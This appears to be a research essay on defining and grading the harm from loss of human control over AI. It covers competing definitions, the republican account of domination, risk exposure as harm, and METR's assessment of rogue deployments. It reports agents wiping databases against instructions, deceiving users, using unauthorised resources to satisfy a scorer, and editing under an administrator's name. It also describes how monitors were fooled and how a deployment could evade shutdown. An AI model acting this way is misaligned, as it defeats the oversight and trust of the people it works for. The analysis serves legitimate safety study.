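# Defining and grading the harm from loss of human control over AI

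## What does loss of control mean, and why is its harm hard to count?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments and AI developers list it among the gravest risks of AI, usually alongside its use to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The harm from those two can be measured in deaths or money. Epidemiologists count the deaths in a pandemic, and insurers add up what a cyberattack cost in ransoms, repairs and lost trade. Loss of control is harder to measure this way. For example, an AI system could copy itself onto rented servers in several countries and defeat every attempt to switch it off, but so far have stolen or damaged nothing and injured nobody. Most people would call that a serious event, even though it would score close to zero on a scale of deaths or money.

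### Hazard, endpoint, severity and likelihood

Risk analysts have terms for such cases, which a lorry with bad brakes can illustrate. A threat model is an explicit account of what causes a harm, by which steps and with what result. In this example, a worn brake line leaks, the driver starts down a long hill, the pedal does nothing, and the lorry runs into the traffic at the bottom. The failed brake is a hazard, meaning a state that could lead to harm but has not yet done so. The harm endpoint is the outcome at which the analyst judges that the harm has occurred, here presumably an injury. Severity is how bad that outcome is, such as a broken arm or nine deaths, and likelihood is how probable it is that the chain of events leads to that outcome. If the road is empty and the lorry rolls to a halt in a field, the severity is nil, however likely a crash was when the brakes failed.

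Someone has to choose what to count as harm. When lorries' brakes fail, a hospital would count injuries, while the haulage firm might count wrecked lorries or every brake failure. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies safety engineering to AI companies, makes this choice explicit. It separates hazardous states from losses, and defines losses as whatever the stakeholders, in this case AI developers and company executives, regard as unacceptable. Their six losses include leaked intellectual property, lost revenue and the loss of human control over the company's own infrastructure or code, but not deaths or injuries.

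An AI system that nobody can stop could be classed as a hazard, like a lorry's failed brake, or as a harm, like the crash that follows. The distinction hardly matters for a lorry on a short hill, because the crash comes soon and the number of casualties is known by evening. An AI system might run for years before it injures anyone, or might never do so, but during that time people have lost the means to intervene.

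Researchers have rarely managed to quantify the harm in loss-of-control scenarios. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions of loss of control. Only 12 described an outcome concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the disruption of critical infrastructure; the rest involve a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and the manipulation of people. For half of the 12, the researchers could use an existing estimate for the same or a very similar disaster. All of these estimates cover the damage from the disaster itself, such as a pandemic or a blackout, and none puts a separate figure on the loss of control that led to it.

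### The competing definitions

The harm is hard to count partly because definitions of loss of control differ on what the event is. The definitions come from quite different kinds of document. The International AI Safety Report is a scientific synthesis written with guidance from over 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) revised the definition given in the first edition a year earlier. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accompanies the EU's AI Act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updates an earlier research agenda. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, was written for emergency planning. The US Artificial Intelligence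 Risk Evaluation Act is a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. The table gives the definitions from the 2025 Safety Report, the EU Code and the bill as quoted in Stix and colleagues.

| Definition | Core of the wording | Can people regain control? | What kind of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | No clear path | General-purpose |
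| Bengio and colleagues, Safety Report, 2026 | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and recovery is "either extremely costly or impossible" | At extreme cost, if at all | General-purpose |
| EU Code of Practice | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No condition | A general-purpose model |
| Bengio and colleagues, Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Systems operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it | No clear path | "Advanced"; the 2025 wording added "such as AGI" |
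| Somani and colleagues, RAND | Human oversight fails to constrain the system adequately, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | No condition | Autonomous and general-purpose |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | The system departs from its instructions, rules, scope or intended goals, alters its constraints, subverts oversight, or is otherwise unpredictable and harmful | No condition | Any AI system |

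The definitions disagree most sharply about recovery. Under the EU wording, a loss of control could last ten minutes. The 2025 Safety Report required that there be no clear way to regain control, which, as Stix and colleagues observed, left open whether a scenario counts if recovery is possible but extremely difficult. The 2026 edition includes such scenarios. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the revised definition because that definition confines the term to catastrophic cases, and it bases its emergency response scheme on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. It adds that a permanent loss need not end in extinction, since people might survive but be marginalised and unable to change their future.

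The revision has its own problem. "Extremely costly" is a judgement of size, so the definition now includes severity but gives no unit for measuring it. Two analysts could agree on every fact of an incident and still disagree about whether anyone lost control, because one considers a billion dollars extreme and the other does not.

The stricter definition has not become standard. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of the company Hugging Face. The paper defines control as lost when people have no dependable way to steer, restrain or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. This looser definition has no condition about regaining control. The differing definitions come from overlapping groups rather than rival schools.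 The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus.

RAND's definition is based on oversight, while most of the others are based on control. Oversight means watching and checking what a system does, and control means being able to change it. Either can exist without the other. Operators might follow an agent's every step in their logs but be unable to stop it, and an agent that nobody watches might still do exactly what its instructions require. RAND's definition also includes "potentially catastrophic" consequences, so whether it covers our idle system on rented servers depends on how broadly we read "potentially".

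*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also includes prediction, defining loss of control as the point when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An erratic AI with no goal of its own would therefore qualify. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that much of this literature never establishes what control is before discussing its loss. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A society could then lose control over an AI system and still secure what it cares about, such as its food supply, or lose its hold on those things without any AI having taken control.

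Definitions also differ on how capable the system must be. Stix and colleagues found some writers who tie loss of control to AI more intelligent than humans, or to superintelligence, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The Singapore Consensus moved closer to Russell's position between 2025 and 2026 by dropping its mention of artificial general intelligence. The American bill sets no minimum capability. Its final clause mentions harm to humanity, but on the natural reading that condition applies only to that clause, so the definition would cover a chatbot that goes against its instructions by answering in prose when asked for a table.

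In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting loss of control, and one of them called the concept "poorly defined to date". Bollinger and colleagues point out that the term technically covers both a chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that gathers resources across the world and resists shutdown. They conclude that loss of control is a matter of degree, and Apollo Research has proposed three degrees.

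Older industries offer limited help in defining "loss of control" because they use the term for different things. Stix and colleagues searched the rules of other safety-critical sectors and found that loss of control of a car can mean a rotation that takes it off the driver's intended path, while for a drone it can mean that the remote pilot cannot command the aircraft. In the nuclear sector, the term covers both a runaway chain reaction, such as Chernobyl's, and a licensed radioactive source that has gone missing.

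### A wiped database

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the wording of the definition. In one small case, a coding agent wiped an entire production database (the live data a service runs on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. Stix and colleagues tried two definitions on the incident. The EU wording can cover it because the user evidently could not direct the system reliably, but the 2025 Safety Report wording does not because regaining control was simple.

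The Safety Report's test concerns only control over the agent, so the second verdict would have been the same if the records had been permanently lost. The 2026 edition does not change the result, because Bengio and colleagues treat present-day cases of AI acting against its users' intentions as reliability problems and reserve the term "loss of control" for something much more severe.

The EU verdict is uncertain for two reasons. Reliability depends on how a system responds to many instructions, so it is unclear whether one flagrant act of disobedience shows that people have lost the ability to direct it. The "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down" is also ambiguous. The database case qualifies if losing any one of these abilities is enough, but not if people must have lost all three, because the user could still stop the agent.

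In a second incident, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business AWS was given a routine bug to fix. According to Bollinger and colleagues, it chose to delete and rebuild the production environment as the most efficient solution, which caused a 13-hour outage. They think the system worked as designed. If so, it is not obvious that anyone lost the ability to direct it, though they failed to foresee how it would carry out the task. The damage here is easy to count in hours but the loss of control is debatable, which is the reverse of the case of the idle system on its rented servers.

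### Active and passive loss of control

Loss of control need not involve a machine acting on a particular day, as both incidents did. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* summarises the 2025 Safety Report's distinction between active and passive forms. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight, whether or not someone designed them to. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems' judgement, until people are no longer really the ones deciding.

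The active form has a fairly clear threat model. Bengio and colleagues, whose chapter on loss of control covers only this form, give three conditions for it: the system has the capabilities to undermine control, it has a propensity to use them, and its deployment gives it the opportunity. An analyst can look for each condition separately and can hope to say when an incident began.

The passive form has no such moment. Each act of delegation may be sensible, and the people involved may be content. The available evidence is of small changes in behaviour. The 2026 Safety Report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra effort. It also describes a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI support for some months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Neither finding amounts to a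 loss of control, and nobody knows how many such findings would. Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees similarly reported that as agents prove useful, operators review the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and unintentionally give away authority.

Definitions differ over whether to include passive loss of control. The 2026 Singapore Consensus expressly covers both forms, while the Safety Report discusses the passive one mostly in its chapter on human autonomy. The choice greatly affects counting, because an endpoint that suits an escape, such as the hour at which an agent left its test environment, has no equivalent in a decade of growing dependence. Yet according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence across social and economic life.

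### Working backwards from the endpoint

The choice of endpoint matters because developers and regulators reason backwards from it. Suppose the endpoint is an AI system running undetected outside its developer's premises. The threat model then has to cover how the system copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtains computing power, stays hidden and survives attempts to remove it. Evaluators can design tests for each step. They already break self-replication down in this way and check, for instance, whether a model can pass the identity verification required for a cloud computing account. A threshold is then a level of performance on those tests at which the developer must add further safeguards.

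If the endpoint is mass death instead, the same tests matter only to the extent that replication would help a system kill, and tests of its ability to attack power grids or design pathogens become the most important. If the endpoint is any departure from instructions, the natural test is to measure how often a system disobeys. Systems already on the market would fail that test, as the wiped database shows.

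Without an agreed endpoint, the later steps have little basis. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The 2026 Safety Report identifies the lack of detailed threat models as a gap in the evidence, and describes the difficulty of determining when a model would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory safeguards. The Singapore Consensus lists defining clear, usable red lines as research still to be done.

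Some laws now require reports of loss of control, and these duties have the same problem. Stix and colleagues worry that false alarms over minor events would lead officials to stop taking reports seriously, and that early warnings would go unrecognised. A regulator who based a reporting duty on the EU wording could expect to hear about the wiped database. The Safety Report's wording would delay the first report until regaining control was already extremely costly or impossible.

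## Is losing control a harm in itself?

An AI system that nobody can switch off, but that has hurt nobody, gets a severity score only if losing control is bad in itself. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe two positions. On the first, which they attribute to Francesca Gomez, loss of control is a harm alongside financial loss and loss of life, and people should prevent it whatever else follows. On the second, which they say is more common, loss of control is a hazard, and only its consequences, such as deaths, suffering or lost opportunities, are harms.

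According to Barrett and colleagues, Gomez's reason is that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm. This is a weak basis for the first position, because distress is a consequence of losing control, and people feel it only if they know they have lost control. On this reasoning, an AI system's escape would be graded as harmless until somebody noticed it. Political philosophy offers a better argument.

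### The kindly master

Republicans, in political philosophy, hold that slaves are unfree because of the power their master has over them, whether or not he uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a well-meaning master who mostly leaves his slaves alone. Defining freedom as only the absence of interference leads to conclusions that republicans find absurd. These slaves would be fairly free, and certainly freer than a cruel master's slaves, and a slave would become freer as he got better at humouring his master.

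Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done most to develop this idea, calls the condition domination. His definition in *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) starts with single choices. One agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates a choice if it has the power to interfere more or less at will. An employer who could sack a worker for political speech dominates the worker's choice to speak, even if the employer never objects to what the worker says. Domination becomes clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs. People have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

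Pettit says that people are less than fully free while another agent has such power over them, even if they learn of it only afterwards. The argument therefore applies to an AI escape that nobody notices, unlike the appeal to psychological harm.

Pettit does not discuss AI in setting out this account, but it extends to AI fairly easily. He already applies it to collective bodies such as a local council, and his test for being an agent is undemanding. A system passes if it can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings, and an AI agent could plausibly do that. Pettit also requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power. This condition is harder to apply to AI because it is debatable what would count as awareness in a machine.

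The philosopher Niko Kolodny's theory of what is wrong with having a master would give a different answer. He thinks the deeper complaint is about ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. As Pettit describes this view, only individual human beings can have a place in such a hierarchy, so presumably no one could rank below an AI system. Kolodny allows that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable, but he considers it less serious.

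The most damaging objection to Pettit is that non-domination may be only a more obscure name for secure non-interference. On that reading, the slaves are badly off because their master might change his mind, and how badly off they are depends on how likely that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to William Paley in 1785. Pettit answers that we can make interference unlikely by improving the master's character or by reducing his power, and that republicans care which one we choose. If the critics are right, the first position reduces to the second, because the only harm left is the probability of later interference.

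### Judging by consequences

The best argument for the second position starts from the idea that control is useful for getting other things. People want to be able to stop an AI system because of what it might otherwise do. Similarly, nobody can command a dead satellite, but operators worry about it only because it might hit something. On this view, an uncontrolled AI system differs from the satellite in how much damage it could do and how likely that damage is, and an assessment of the consequences already covers both.

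People also don't necessarily lose power whenever an AI system gains some. Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that most discussion of AI takeover has been aimed at showing that AI systems might seize vast power. A further argument is needed to show that this would leave humans disempowered, and Bales finds that this step has been comparatively neglected.

Counting only consequences also makes it easier to compare loss of control with other harms. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) takes this approach, defining severity as how many people an event affects and to what degree. In principle, a loss-of-control event and a pandemic could then be measured on the same scale.

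In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential catastrophes as events that destroy humanity's potential, and sorts them by the kind of future that people become locked into. The three kinds are extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form "with little or no value". The third kind is often helpful to people who think that losing control is a catastrophe in itself, since it shows that an outcome can be among the worst possible even if everyone survives. But Ord judges a future by how much value it holds. A future outside human control would qualify if it were terrible, and the lack of control would be the cause of the catastrophe or part of what made life there so poor. The dystopia category therefore supports their view only if we add that a future without human control must be nearly worthless.

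The second position, which counts only consequences, may be right about what matters, but it depends on forecasts that analysts may be unable to make reliably. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* considers whether risk analysts could estimate the probability of harm from loss of control step by step, as they do for cyberattacks. It concludes that the method fails at every stage. There is no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps that can be quantified, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to take a base rate, and tests of how inclined models are to misbehave are too immature to supply the numbers.

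### A benevolent AI system that nobody can remove

A test case separates the two positions. Suppose an AI system runs a country's power grid, hospitals and food supply. It does this better than any human administration has, and it asks people what they want and provides it. Nobody can remove or overrule it.

For a republican, these people have already suffered a serious loss. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues this from Pettit's earlier work. Consulting people is not enough, because power is compatible with freedom only if those subject to it can check it, and the ultimate check on a government is that citizens can overthrow it. A promise that the system will never want to harm anyone is not enough either, because people still live at its mercy if it could harm them should it want to. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the system's design made it unable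 to act against human interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence.

A person can depend on someone without being dominated by them, as one of Pettit's examples shows. Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can now frustrate her wishes, but he does not dominate her, because he acts on her instructions and she can end the arrangement. The republican complaint about the country in the test case is entirely that its people cannot recall the AI system. If they could do so at a day's notice, they would be in Andrea's position.

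A legal right to recall an AI system would not necessarily end its domination of people. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) compares a superintelligent system with an independent central bank, which does not dominate the public partly because legislators can change its mandate and occasionally do. People facing a far more capable system might have the same legal right but be unable to use it in practice. The usual republican remedy of reforming the institution would not address the source of the system's power, which is the gap in capability.

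Someone who counts only consequences must score the harm so far as zero, because the patients are well and the lights are on. They would still count the risk that the system will change or fail, which is the chance of that happening multiplied by the damage it would then do. This risk may be very large, given how much depends on the system and how hard it would be to regain control, but it shrinks as the evidence of benevolence improves, and a perfect guarantee would reduce it to zero. They could also count as a harm the loss of any better future that people would have chosen if the system had not been in their way. Ord's test gives much the same answer, because a flourishing country is not a dystopia.

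Luck (2024) takes a middle position in *Freedom, AI and God*. He agrees with Sparrow that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, but denies that this would make its existence a bad outcome. He imagines a humanity so corrupted by luxury that it sets out to destroy every rival civilisation in the galaxy. Luck prefers a future in which the AI system can act against human interests and stops the attack to one in which it cannot and the slaughter goes ahead. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to intervene for the right reasons. He also notes that parents have unchecked power over small children, and that few people would want to abolish it.

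Luck's argument is about whether such a system would be bad on balance, so the system could still cause a harm that its benefits outweigh. For example, a patient whose life is saved by an amputation still loses a leg. A severity scale could therefore record the lost freedom in the test case even if Luck is right, as long as its users did not treat the score as a judgment of the system overall.

The republican argument is weaker for the idle system on its rented servers. Pettit holds that an agent dominates you if it can interfere with your basic liberties now, however unlikely it is to do so. An agent that might later acquire the means to interfere creates only a possibility of domination, which should worry you in proportion to its probability. An AI system that resists every attempt at removal but has no power over anyone's choices belongs to this latter kind. People can lose the ability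 to stop a system without falling under its power, and Pettit objects only to being under its power. On his account, the system that runs the hospitals would score high and the one on the servers might not score at all, so the account cannot by itself justify treating every loss of control as a harm.

### Is exposure to risk a harm?

The idle system might still get a harm score because it exposes people to danger, and some lawyers and philosophers think that exposure is already a harm. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives the example of Beth, who drives drunk and narrowly misses Adam, a pedestrian who never notices her. Most people would agree that Beth did something wrong, but it is much less obvious that Adam is worse off.

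The law has usually required more than this before awarding damages. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, collect statements of the rule that claims for negligence and similar wrongs require harm, including one from the legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein. But Finkelstein (2003), in *Is Risk a Harm?*, argues that exposure to risk can meet this requirement because it is itself a harm, comparable to an outcome such as physical injury. Others have defended this view, including in an essay in the law journal Lex Loci (2013).

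The legal philosopher Stephen Perry (not Adar's co-author) objects that the supposed harm may be only a product of our ignorance. If the world is deterministic, it was settled from the start whether Beth's car would hit Adam. With full information, we could divide the people exposed to a danger into those it will injure and those who will lose nothing. No one would be harmed by the risk alone. According to Lex Loci, Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcomes are the only harms worth compensating, which is the point in dispute. The reply shows that Perry has assumed part of his conclusion, but it gives no independent reason to think that Adam lost anything.

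Other critics reach Perry's conclusion through different arguments. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, criticizes the use of frequentist risk, roughly how often people in similar circumstances come to harm. American regulators rely on this measure, and a 1980 Supreme Court decision on benzene encouraged them to. Adler thinks the practice has no normative basis, and that imposing such a risk should be neither a tort nor a crime if those require harm. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, considers lawsuits over defective products that have not yet injured the plaintiff, an issue that deeply divides American courts. She concludes that risk alone does not set back anyone's interests, and argues separately that the law should not compensate for it.

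That second step is a reason not to rely too heavily on the law here. A court may refuse to make a defendant pay because such claims would be endless or hard to price, but someone grading an AI incident has no damages to award. Still, the critics seem to have the stronger case on the narrower question. We can explain why Beth's driving matters by what it could have done to Adam, and it adds little to say that he also suffered a harm he could never detect. Even if Finkelstein is right, a harm that consists in being at risk presumably grows and shrinks with the risk. Counting that harm would give the idle system a score, but the score would depend on the same doubtful forecasts as before.

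### Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method used by safety engineers, keeps these categories apart. It treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. As *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) explains, the analyst first lists the losses that stakeholders want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then maps who or what controls each process and by which commands, works out how each command could become unsafe, and finally identifies what could cause that.

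Barrett and colleagues apply the method to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chat messages and flags bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bomb threat, which will lead to that loss under worst-case conditions. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because someone fails to give it, gives it when they should not, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps it up too long or stops it too soon. In the example, the human overseers might leave a faulty agent running or withdraw it too late.

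In this scheme, loss of control is a possible cause of harm. Barrett and colleagues write that a system with controls leaves its safe limits because control has been lost. In their example, the agency could lose control of its agent for a month without any loss in the STPA sense, if nobody planted a bomb. They report both positions but in practice take the second.

STPA does not require that choice. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which shares an author with Barrett's paper, counts loss of control itself among its six losses, and each of its eight hazards leads to several of them. It links one hazard, a deployment whose dependencies prevent safe rollback or shutdown, to damaged reputation, lost revenue and loss of control. That hazard is nearly the same thing as loss of control, since a company that cannot shut a system down has arguably lost control of it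 already. This overlap is not a problem in STPA, which traces links from hazards to losses to find safeguards and never adds the losses up.

### Scoring the same harm twice

If losing control is a harm in itself, an incident in which nobody was hurt gets a severity score on the day it happens. The same incident has no severity yet if only consequences count, and the analyst can record only a probability of later harm. Adding the loss of control to its consequences often counts one harm twice, but a severity scale may well do so because each seems to capture something the other misses.

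Suppose an AI system takes over a regional power grid and nobody can remove it. Analysts estimate a one in ten chance that it will cause a blackout that kills 1,000 people, for an expected toll of 100 deaths. A panel then judges the loss of control itself to be as bad as 50 deaths, for a total of 150 on the scale. If the panel chose its figure because an uncontrolled grid is dangerous, both numbers include deaths from the same possible blackout.

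The panel could check this using Pettit's distinction between concern that is proportional to the chance of a power being used and concern that remains whatever that chance is. It could repeat its judgement assuming that neither the blackout nor anything like it will ever happen. Some of the 50 might remain, because the system would still control people's heating and light, and only that part should be added to the expected deaths. For the idle system on its servers, probably nothing would remain. The same check works when people lose control gradually through delegation and there is no single day on which to enter a score.

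A score for risk exposure cannot pass this check, since it falls to zero along with the risk. It can also lead to double counting. If the blackout happens and kills 1,000 people, the register will show 1,100 deaths unless the 100 expected deaths recorded earlier are removed.

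## Does unauthorised operation count before any damage occurs?

Analysts could avoid forecasting harm by placing the endpoint at an event they can observe. One proposal is the moment when AI agents start running without human knowledge or permission. The idle system on its rented servers would already have reached this endpoint, whatever it did next.

### What makes a deployment rogue

The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which applies it to any deployment of a model without the developer's safety measures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead defines it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

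These definitions don't always cover the same cases. A thief who runs a stolen model in his own data centre has made a rogue deployment in Redwood's sense, but perhaps not in METR's, since the thief is human and knows about it. METR's definition fits loss of control better, because the thief is misusing the model.

The "or" between knowledge and permission in METR's wording is ambiguous. If people must lack both, a deployment stops being rogue as soon as a security team notices it, even if the team cannot stop it. METR can hardly mean this, because it asks whether a rogue deployment could survive a company's attempt to shut it down. But if lacking either is enough, a job that somebody approved and everybody has since forgotten also counts as rogue.

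Redwood Research calls a rogue deployment an "instrumental" catastrophe because it makes an actual catastrophe, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war, likely and much harder to prevent. Causing a catastrophe takes a lot of work, which gives safety measures many chances to catch the AI, whereas starting a rogue deployment takes little work and removes those measures. That is a good reason to raise an alarm when a rogue deployment starts, but it doesn't show that anyone has been harmed by then. Risk analysts would call what Redwood describes a hazard.

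### METR's assessment of four companies

METR published its report in May 2026, after a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It assessed the AI agents that these companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR private information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers). METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one. It assessed whole companies rather than single models so that it could repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product release.

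The report sorts its evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether agents might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed against the company's safeguards). These categories closely match the three conditions Bengio and colleagues give for active loss of control.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model and collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past the company's monitoring. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the two groups apart, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026),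 an 80,000 Hours podcast episode on the findings.

Some of the evidence on motive comes from METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which scores 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Each is scored for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

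These numbers are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. Eighteen incidents come from METR's own evaluations, where staff found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. Another 24 come from public documents, and participating companies supplied two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 appear in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, perhaps only because Anthropic discloses more than its competitors.

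METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task, or to seem to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. But an agent trying only to finish its task may still have reason to seek more computing power than it has. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model but found that the account had no credit left. It searched online for somebody offering a free AI model and used that instead, after noting that the scorer would check only the output.

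On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in natural language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality. Rein disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught him almost at once if they had been reading his notes the way they can read a model's reasoning.

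METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. This conclusion is about what agents could have done, and the worst of the 44 incidents only approached the severity that a minimal rogue deployment would have required. It also does not cover indirect ways of undermining human control, which need no rogue deployment.

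METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its information, and participants could redact what they did approve. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. The assessment's age is probably a more serious limit now, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. Its reassuring finding about robustness applies to last winter's models, and it tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

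### Robustness as a grade

METR's idea of robustness offers a way to grade a rogue deployment without forecasting deaths, by how much effort people would need to find and stop it.

| What the rogue deployment can survive | Could agents achieve this in early 2026? |
|---|---|
| Casual notice by the person using the agent | Plausibly, for a small deployment |
| An active investigation by the company | Not at any significant scale |
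| A high-priority effort to shut it down | No |

80,000 Hours explains that, at the lowest level, an agent could take roughly as much computing power as its user had access to, run other agents on it, and hide this from casual oversight. METR similarly grades the 44 incidents by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. Its four tiers range from staying within the task's bounds to resisting a human investigation or shutdown.

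A robustness grade depends on the defender as well as the agents. A deployment that lasts for months at a company with no monitoring might last an hour at a more careful one. This dependence is reasonable when the question is whether a particular company has lost control, but it makes companies hard to compare, because if a firm improved its security, the effect on its grade would look the same as if its agents had become less capable.

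Avoiding detection and resisting shutdown are also different abilities, and a single scale combines them. Redwood Research thinks that rogue deployments inside a developer's own data centre may be much harder to prevent than the theft of a model's weights. Such a deployment would be hard to detect but easier to shut down than a stolen copy, because the developer knows where the machines are and can turn off the whole building if necessary. A copy on servers abroad might be noticed quickly and still run for years.

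Real incidents will rarely provide enough evidence to assign a full grade. If an employee happens to find a rogue deployment and ends it that afternoon, nobody learns whether it could have survived a determined search. Exercises like Rein's can provide some of the missing evidence, but the grade is then partly an estimate of what would have happened.

Even a perfect robustness grade would measure persistence (how hard a system is to stop), not how much harm it does. A deployment that survived every shutdown attempt and did nothing else would get the highest grade. The grade also omits size, which is why METR had to add "significant scale" to its finding about investigations. How far a system can replicate or acquire resources is measured separately.

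### Persistence that nobody has detected

Another possible endpoint is undetected persistence, which an AI system reaches once it has run for a set period, perhaps a week, without anyone noticing. The argument for it is that people cannot decide to stop a system they don't know is running, so they have lost control in practice even if the off switch works.

This endpoint classifies some cases differently from the previous one. People must know about the idle system, because it has defeated every attempt to switch it off, so its persistence is no longer undetected. A misbehaving agent that a monitor catches quickly would not qualify either. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes. A person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued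 for another two and a half hours. A scale based on undetected time would leave out most of this delay, because it came after detection.

The main difficulty is counting events that nobody has detected. The number of known cases would rise when a company improved its monitoring and fall when the monitoring got worse, and a company that never looked would record no cases. METR says it cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report incidents much more severe than its 44. Analysts therefore have to date such events after discovering them, or estimate how many they have missed.

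An event can be dated afterwards if records survive. OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that this became public in September, though OpenAI had apparently known for months. The published account still dated one step to 26 May, when the agents began making edits under an administrator's name. Similarly, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered events in the Hugging Face incident between 26 June and 13 July.

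The wiki case also shows that "undetected" is ambiguous unless we specify by whom. The company knew about them long before the public did, so two analysts could reach very different figures for how long the agents went undetected. At a hearing in September 2026, Senator Andy Kim warned that policymakers do not know the full scale of such incidents because many may never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

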